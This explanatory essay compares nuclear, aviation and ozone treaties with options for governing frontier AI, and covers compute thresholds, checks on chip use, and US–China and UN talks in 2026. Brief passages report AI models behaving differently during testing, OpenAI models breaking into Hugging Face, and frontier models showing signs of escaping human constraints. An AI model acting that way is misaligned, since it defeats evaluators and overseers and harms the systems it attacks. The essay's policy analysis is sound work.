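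CFCs were unusually easy to control. A few chemical companies made most of them, with DuPont alone producing about a quarter, and industry developed substitutes within several years. Governments could calculate each country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and scientists could provide an independent check by measuring CFCs in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

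Like ozone-depleting chemicals, advanced AI chips come from a few dominant suppliers, but dangerous AI models have no good substitute. A substitute would have to be able to find new drugs without being able to help design a pathogen, and Gates admits that the two abilities are hard to separate. Air monitoring can detect emissions of banned ozone-depleting chemicals, but it can't detect a secretly trained model.

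The later deadlines would also be risky for AI. Ozone loss depended on the world's total emissions, so a poor country that used CFCs for ten more years made it only slightly worse. But one country that let anyone use a model capable of designing pathogens could endanger the whole world, however careful the others were. The fund would be more useful, since it could pay for regulators and testing in countries that can't afford them.

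The table compares the most important features of the three models. The last row covers the periods from the founding of the IAEA to the Additional Protocol, from the Chicago Convention to compulsory audits, and from the Vienna Convention to the end of CFC production in industrialized countries.

| Feature | Nuclear | Aviation | Ozone | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Something to count | Uranium and plutonium | Aircraft, licenses, accidents | Tonnes made and traded | Chips, but not copies of models |
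| Few suppliers | Yes, for the key materials | Yes, for large airliners | Yes | Yes, for advanced chips |
| Substitutes | Other sources of electricity | Unnecessary, as flying continues | Yes | None that reliably separates good uses from bad |
| Shared interest in safety | Strong after 1962 | Strong | Strong | Partial, because speed brings advantages |
| Time to mature | 40 years | 55 years | 11 years | Not yet begun |

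### One organization or several

Scholars had worked on combining such models for several years before Gates's essay. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues divided the possible work among four types of institution. The team included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities.

| Institution | Work | A similar body | Main difficulty |
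| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on risks and opportunities | The UN's climate science panel | Little settled research, political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | ICAO or the IAEA | Slow standard-setting, persuading countries to join |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Widen access to advanced AI | Gavi, which funds vaccines | Dangerous abilities spread with useful ones |
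| AI Safety Project | Carry out joint safety research | CERN, the physics laboratory | Access to companies' models, shortage of researchers |

Gates's three examples mostly belong in the second row. The Gates Foundation helped found Gavi, an institution like the one in the third row, in 2000. Gavi negotiates vaccine prices with manufacturers and shares the cost with poorer countries. Its absence from his three models is surprising, given how much he wants AI to help farmers and patients in those countries. Ho and colleagues doubt that access to AI alone would be enough, because people also need electricity, training and local companies that can adapt the technology.

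The most fully developed design for a rule-setting body is modeled on aviation regulation. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, while national regulators dealt with the companies. This arrangement should make it easier to protect trade secrets than if foreign inspectors visited every laboratory. Participating countries would restrict imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

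Countries often fail to punish rule-breakers because each hopes another will take on the burden. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring each country to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Enforcement would then be automatic, and governments would have to act together to stop it.

The restrictions on goods would be hard to apply. A customs officer can test a refrigerator for CFCs but cannot tell whether someone designed it with an uncertified model. Members of the Montreal Protocol considered a similar ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as some electronics, and decided in 1993 that it was not feasible. AI will soon be used to make almost everything, so a ban covering whole supply chains would be even harder to enforce. Restrictions on chips and on direct access to AI services look more practical.

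A later proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), relies mainly on access to chips. An International AI Agency would monitor national rules, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. This would give governments a strong reason to join, much as the Montreal trade rules did. The import ban would have less influence on a country that can make its own chips or already has plenty.

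The Carnegie Endowment argues that no single body could do all this work. It expects a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with different members, in which one might assess the science while others set standards, widen access or deal with security. Climate policy already works this way. Existing bodies could take on part of the work, with the World Health Organization covering AI in medicine and ICAO covering AI in aircraft. Small groups of countries could also act first, as the G7 did in 1989 when it set up the Financial Action Task Force to combat money laundering. The task force is not based on a treaty, but banks tend to do less business with countries on its blacklist.

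A regime complex is more realistic than one organization that combines nuclear inspectors, aviation engineers and ozone chemists, and it is quicker to start. The drawback is that it would scatter responsibility for AI internationally, just as responsibility is now scattered within governments, which is why Gates wants a national coordinating body. The Carnegie Endowment acknowledges that such arrangements can leave gaps, duplicate work and let countries choose the forum that suits them. A small secretariat that tracked who was responsible for what would reduce the problem without requiring governments to merge institutions.

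Speed remains a problem for every design. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to produce each assessment, and a report on AI would be out of date by then. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure of their organization within six months of a summit, which was very optimistic given that the IAEA took four years to set up.

### Checking a rule about AI

Inspectors can check compliance with some AI rules much more easily than with others. Baker studied one of the easier kinds, rules on training models with thousands of specialized chips. Such a rule might require approval from an independent safety auditor before anyone starts a very large training run.

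A proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, which Baker builds on, provides part of the answer. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on, and the developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors would examine a sample of the chips, check that the record accounted for the snapshots, and repeat small parts of the calculation to see whether the record was accurate. The developer could keep most of its data and code secret. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips were and check that nobody had tampered with them.

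Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that governments managed in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear missiles, which is surely more sensitive information than the location of a data center. But the conclusion depends on substantial preparation. Engineers have to develop secure, private and affordable ways to check chips, and governments have to set up an initial, incomplete system that they can strengthen later.

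The second piece supports Gates's wish to start early. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones, and American and Soviet inspectors checked intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. A modest register of large chip clusters might therefore be worth having even if it missed some, because officials would learn to run it and governments would get used to the idea.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more skeptical. It points out that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that no comparable method can yet detect an AI system's potential harms in advance. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's components do, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

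The two works disagree less than they seem to, because they concern different rules. Inspectors might be able to confirm how many chips a company used and for how long, but they would find it much harder to confirm that the resulting model could not help anyone make a pathogen. Test results would provide some evidence, but a model might behave differently during testing, or a user might later draw out an ability the testers had missed. The rule Gates wants most, mandatory monitoring of models that can design new molecules, depends on judging what a model can do, so it is one of the harder kinds to verify internationally.

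### A threshold that goes out of date

Lawmakers often decide which models to regulate by the number of calculations used to train them, because this is easier to measure than danger. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations, which makes these thresholds less reliable.

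*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If that continues, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁶ / 6*ᵗ* after *t* years. The last column of the table shows how many chips would be needed to complete the training in 90 days if each carried out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly the speed of a leading 2023 chip.

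| Years from now | Operations needed | Share of a 10²⁶ threshold | Chips needed for 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 100% | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 17% | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.8% | 900 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 0.5% | 150 |

If a model barely reaches California's threshold today, a developer could train an equally capable one below the European threshold about 15 months from now. After two years, it would take less than 3 percent of the computing power in California's threshold. Inspectors would also have far more places to watch, because a cluster of 32,000 chips needs a large building and a lot of electricity, while 900 would fit into an ordinary data center among other customers' machines. With newer chips, a developer would need even fewer.

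The estimate is uncertain, and progress may slow. But even at the older rate that Ho and colleagues cited in 2023, with the required computation falling tenfold every two years, the requirement would fall to 10²⁵ operations after two years.

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may already be too high. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If so, a rule that began at 10²⁶ would not have covered them. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind the models had typically been too high. Regulators would therefore need the developers' records and a way to check them.

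This is much less of a problem for nuclear inspectors. Critics may dispute the 8 kg figure for plutonium, but the amount needed for a bomb doesn't fall by five-sixths every year. An AI treaty that set a fixed threshold would be out of date before many parliaments had ratified it.

The Montreal Protocol offers the best remedy. Governments could write the threshold into a schedule that members can change by vote, on the advice of a technical panel, and lower it as algorithms improve. To keep pace with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, they would have to cut it by about 14 percent every month. Baker also recommends that any such threshold change with algorithmic efficiency. But a lower threshold would cover more universities, small companies and harmless models. It would work better as a first filter for choosing which models to test, with governments basing their next steps on the results.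 They would again have to judge models' abilities, but for far fewer models.

### Who would deal with jobs

None of Gates's three models governs employment. The IAEA protects people from nuclear weapons and ICAO from plane crashes, but neither offers a way to help a bookkeeper replaced by an AI agent. The Montreal Protocol's fund is slightly more relevant because it kept some people in work by helping factories convert to new chemicals, though preserving jobs was never its purpose. Most of the scholarly designs also concentrate on dangerous AI models and access to useful ones rather than employment.

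The International Labour Organization (ILO), which governments founded in 1919, is an existing international body for work and now has 187 members. Each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to its annual conference, so the people Gates wants to consult already have votes there. The conference adopts nonbinding recommendations and conventions that bind only the countries that ratify them. The ILO also helps governments draft labor laws and has members report on their compliance, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

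The International Labour Organization (ILO) already has a convention that fits the AI transition fairly well. The Termination of Employment Convention of 1982 requires employers who plan dismissals for technological reasons to inform and consult workers' representatives and notify the authorities. Only about 35 countries have ratified it. The United States has not, and it has ratified just 14 of the ILO's more than 190 conventions.

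Without a new treaty, the ILO could help countries measure AI job losses in the same way, so that Denmark's figures could be compared with America's. It already studies which occupations are exposed to AI, and in 2025 it estimated with the Polish research institute NASK that one worker in four has a job with some exposure. If governments wanted binding rules, the ILO could also draft a convention, though its conference usually discusses a new convention in two successive years before voting.

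The International Labour Organization (ILO) could not pay displaced workers, collect a token tax or order a company to keep its staff. It also could not solve the trade problem that Gates admits his Human Reserved idea would cause. If one country kept robots out of its furniture factories and another didn't, the second could probably sell cheaper chairs to the first. The ILO cannot impose a tariff on those chairs or stop another country from retaliating against one, so the two governments would have to settle the matter through their trade agreements.

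## Whether the United States, China and other states would join

Gates accepts that a global AI organization would need some cooperation between the United States and China. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met twice in the three months after his essay appeared and discussed AI both times. They agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI and warn each other of serious incidents, but set no binding limits.

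### The September summit

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but no second meeting followed. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Under Trump, trade negotiators took over the discussions of AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two sides held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, at a round of talks shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

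Both governments published the results of Xi's visit after it ended on 25 September. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House's announcement of an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. The official Chinese list, summarized in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), includes the same dialogue and channel but uses the term "artificial intelligence".

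The two accounts differ only in what they call the technology, and neither defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear what would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, though analysts valued the new working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating.

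The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models shows why the definition matters. The United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. American officials might have treated an attack by one American company's software on another company as a domestic crime and not told Beijing, even though Chinese developers also publish their models on Hugging Face. To send an alert, officials would also have needed to learn of the attack in time, and no general federal law requires AI companies to report such events. California's 2025 law does, but the reports go to a state emergency office and are usually due within 15 days. The reporting duty in Gates's December letter would therefore also make the channel with China more useful.

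The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, but they did not promise until 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. China has sometimes refused to answer American calls. In February 2023, its defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before an emergency.

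There are signs that China has thought about the missing details. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, cites someone close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. It suggests three:

- **Classifying risks.** The two sides would agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behavior amount to a serious loss of control.
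- **Reporting incidents.** They would settle which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report.
- **Including others.** More countries would have a voice in the discussion.

An agreement on reporting would have made using the channel close to a rule, because each side would have had a duty to report and faced a consequence for failing to do so.

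### What came of the November round

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention such an agreement. It reports that Xi called on both countries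 to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue (September) | Next exchange by November | Next round in November |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Military AI (November) | Humans involved in major military decisions | Not mentioned |
| Safety in general (November) | Military agreement includes other, unnamed safeguards | Xi calls for coordination and human control |

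Neither account describes a separate session of the AI dialogue, a definition of an incident, or an exchange on testing. The governments therefore met their November deadline only in that their presidents talked about AI. They either did the detailed work without publicity or fell behind on it.

The military understanding covers more than the 2024 nuclear agreement, but it is vaguer. Bessent referred to "any military decisions" at one point and only to major operations at another. An officer who spends a few seconds approving each target an AI system picks would also count as "involved". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. Still, the understanding relates to Gates's fear of autonomous weapons.

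Xi and Trump were unusually friendly in Shenzhen. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). But three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect those curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington to test the détente.

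One advantage of putting AI under the trade talks is that those negotiators meet often and have other reasons to keep meeting, unlike the officials who went to Geneva in 2024. But the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the work on AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December in Miami, at the summit of the G20, a group of large economies.

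### Why Washington rejects global governance

The Trump administration is willing to talk to China about AI but not to accept international rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the dialogue in September but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

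Trump told the APEC leaders much the same, though reports of his wording differ. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) says he opposed "any form of robust regulation", which would include American laws. Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* reports the phrase, in Turkish, as "globalist regulation". The second version is more likely because it matches Kratsios's language and the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In both versions, he said the United States would not let it happen. He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said people must manage its bad elements very carefully.

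The Trump administration's position is a harder obstacle for Gates than rivalry with China. An alert channel and exchanges on testing are compatible with that position, but a global AI organization with authority over American models is not, and Trump's term lasts until January 2029. Congress, to which Gates addressed his December letter, cannot negotiate a treaty on its own, but it could fund American participation in joint research or write reporting rules that other countries can match.

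Biology may be the exception. In his 2025 speech to the United Nations, Trump promised to lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using AI to check compliance. Gates wants AI models themselves to be monitored, which Trump's plan would not do. Still, a president who accepts international enforcement against biological weapons may find it easier to discuss AI models that help people make them.

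### The United Nations

The UN already has two bodies for AI, which the General Assembly created without a vote in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. Its job is to assess the evidence in annual reports that inform policy but do not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and others.

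The United States voted against the list of panel members in February 2026, and its delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay also voting against it. The panel still includes American scientists, because members don't represent their governments.

The panel produced a preliminary report in July 2026, about five months after the assembly appointed its members, which is far faster than the UN's climate panel works. The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva the same month. It could share experience, hear the panel and publish a summary by its co-chairs, but it could not adopt binding rules, inspect companies or order countries to act. The assembly had limited both bodies to civilian uses of AI, so they cannot take up military AI, the subject on which Bessent reported the most progress in Shenzhen.

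The second Dialogue is due in New York in 2027. Its co-chairs will then consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a nonbinding 2024 UN agreement on technology. At best, the result will be a list of shared priorities, which governments would still have to turn into commitments.

These bodies matter most to countries that belong to no other international AI initiative. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, had joined none of seven prominent initiatives, and only seven countries had joined them all. The panel also gives governments a common source of evidence that they had some part in choosing, unlike a report from an American company or a Chinese ministry.

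### China's offers and their price

China supports a kind of international cooperation on AI that the United States rejects. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and Xi Jinping promoted the idea at that year's APEC summit in South Korea. The proposal emphasizes sharing technology with developing countries and coordinating national rules and standards, rather than inspections like those of the nuclear inspectorate Gates mentions. The United States is very unlikely to join a body that China proposed and would host, and without American developers the organization would lack influence over many of the strongest models.

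Chinese officials have begun to talk more about the dangers of AI at home. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The same month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

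An essay in a party journal does not commit the government to anything, and China has a strategic reason to favor global limits. It is behind in the most capable models, so a cap on those models would restrain American companies first. But if China only wanted to slow the United States, it would not need to warn its own officials about extinction. The new standards will be a better test of its intentions because they would cost Chinese companies money.

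China would give up more under Gates's preferred rule on biology, which would in effect ban publishing the most capable models for download. The best downloadable models are Chinese, while the strongest American models mostly stay on their makers' own computers. The ban would take away a good part of China's influence abroad and remove some of American companies' cheapest competitors. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for something in return, most obviously chips.

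### The Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it for a "Manchester Compact". On 30 November, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses.

The G20 is a promising place to negotiate the compact. It includes the United States, China, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and India, but also Brazil, South Africa and the African Union. That makes it much more representative than a meeting of AI powers and far smaller than the UN. However, it works by consensus, has no permanent staff, and cannot penalize a member that breaks a promise. Any strong commitment in the compact would need American consent, and the United States has already asked the group to stay out of AI governance.

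Support for international agreements on AI can disappear quickly, as Britain has seen. In November 2023 it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks. Fifteen months later in Paris, China signed a broader declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. Incident disclosure seems to be the part of the Manchester Compact most likely to survive, because the United States and China have already accepted the principle between themselves.

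Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Gates wants governments to do both at once. If every country waited for the others, the compact would have no national regulators to carry it out.

### Three routes to a global organization

States could reach a global AI organization by three main routes. The estimates of speed in the table are rough and rest on precedents.

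| Route | Who is inside | Likely speed | What it could enforce | Who would object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–China agreement, widened later | Two countries, then any that sign up | Months for a statement, one to three years to widen | What each government imposes on its own companies | Allies and developing countries given a finished text, American opponents of any deal with China |
| Club of AI and chip countries | Perhaps a dozen governments, including both powers | One to three years for common guidelines | Denial of chips, chipmaking equipment and market access | Countries left outside, China over Taiwan and chip curbs, Washington over outside control |
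| Universal UN body | Up to 193 countries | Five years or more | Little without the Security Council, where five countries have vetoes | The United States above all |

A deal between two countries can quickly lead to a wider agreement. In November 2014 Presidents Obama and Xi announced climate targets together, and 13 months later nearly every country adopted the Paris Agreement. Other countries no longer had the excuse that they were waiting for the two biggest emitters to act. But the United States has since left the agreement twice, which shows that a later president can abandon what two presidents arrange. An AI deal would have the same weakness unless both countries wrote it into law.

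The closest precedent for the club is the Nuclear Suppliers Group. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting quietly in London to agree on what they would not sell and what conditions they would put on other sales. They published guidelines in 1978. China joined in 2004, and the group now has 48 members. Its history suggests that rivals can cooperate on exports when each fears what a third party might do with them. Many developing countries have long seen the group as a cartel that keeps technology from them.

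The UN route is the slowest. The General Assembly decided in December 2019 to negotiate a convention on cybercrime and adopted the text five years later, and countries then still had to ratify it. If an AI treaty took as long, any technical limits in it would be out of date before it was finished.

Gates's call for early talks among host and supply-chain countries implies which countries would belong to the group. The United States and China qualify as hosts, and Britain and France probably do. The supply-chain countries include the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea and Japan, which supply memory and materials.

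It also adds Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and keeps it out of the UN. Leaving Taiwan out would exclude the most important chip manufacturer, but China would not take part if Taiwan were admitted as a state. APEC avoids this problem because its members join as economies, and Taiwan takes part as "Chinese Taipei". The same arrangement could work for technical talks on chips and model testing, though China had much less power to refuse when it accepted the APEC terms in 1991.

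In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the AI supply chain, with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and others. It shows that the Trump administration is willing to work with small groups of countries on chips. But Pax Silica is meant to make its members less dependent on China, whereas Gates's proposal needs China to take part.

Developing countries would object most to the club, and with reason. A hospital in Kenya, for example, might run a free Chinese model on its own computer to help nurses read test results. If the club banned new downloadable models above some level of ability, the hospital could keep its old one but would have to pay an American or Chinese company for anything better. No African government would have voted on that rule. Gates, who cares a great deal about such hospitals, could meet part of the objection by offering outsiders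 cheap access to monitored models, help with setting up regulators, and seats on the body that sets the limits.

These countries also have some bargaining power. A rule on downloads works only if nobody hosts the files, and any country with a large data center could host them. India and the Gulf states are building many such centers. A club that began with a dozen members would therefore need to admit more fairly soon.

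The club suits Gates's aims best of the three options because its members would be powerful enough to enforce a rule and few enough to agree on one. Only the bilateral approach is possible while Trump is president, but the two are compatible. American and Chinese officials could define a reportable incident in 2027 and invite the chip countries to adopt the same definition.

### From talks to enforcement

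Governments have come closer to meeting Gates's request for talks than his other requests. The UN held its first Dialogue on AI before his essay appeared. Since then, the United States and China have begun their own dialogue, and Britain has put AI on the G20's agenda for 2027. The chip countries have not met with China in the way he proposes.

**Shared evidence** is at an early stage. The UN panel can tell governments what researchers know, but it cannot make companies hand over test results. Governments have been building expertise in testing models through a network of national AI institutes, which began in 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. China is not a member. Bessent expected an exchange on testing, which would begin to make up for China's absence and would not need a treaty.

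No standards for frontier models bind both the United States and China. The understanding on military AI comes closest, but it has no published text. China's promised life-cycle standards and the European Union's existing rules may converge with American practice over time, since companies prefer to build one product for several markets. But Gates asked for clear criteria for extreme risks such as bioterrorism, and no rival governments have begun to write these together.

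No international body can make a country or company obey a rule about AI. The strongest enforcement tool available is control over advanced chips, which a club of countries could offer to those that follow its rules and withhold from those that don't. But the United States restricts China's access in order to stay ahead, whatever China does about safety, so China has nothing to gain by complying. Chip controls may also be becoming less effective. Bessent said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it is still allowed to buy because it is trying to develop its own, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. If he is right, there is still time to offer chips in exchange for following safety rules, but the United States would have to value those rules more than its lead.
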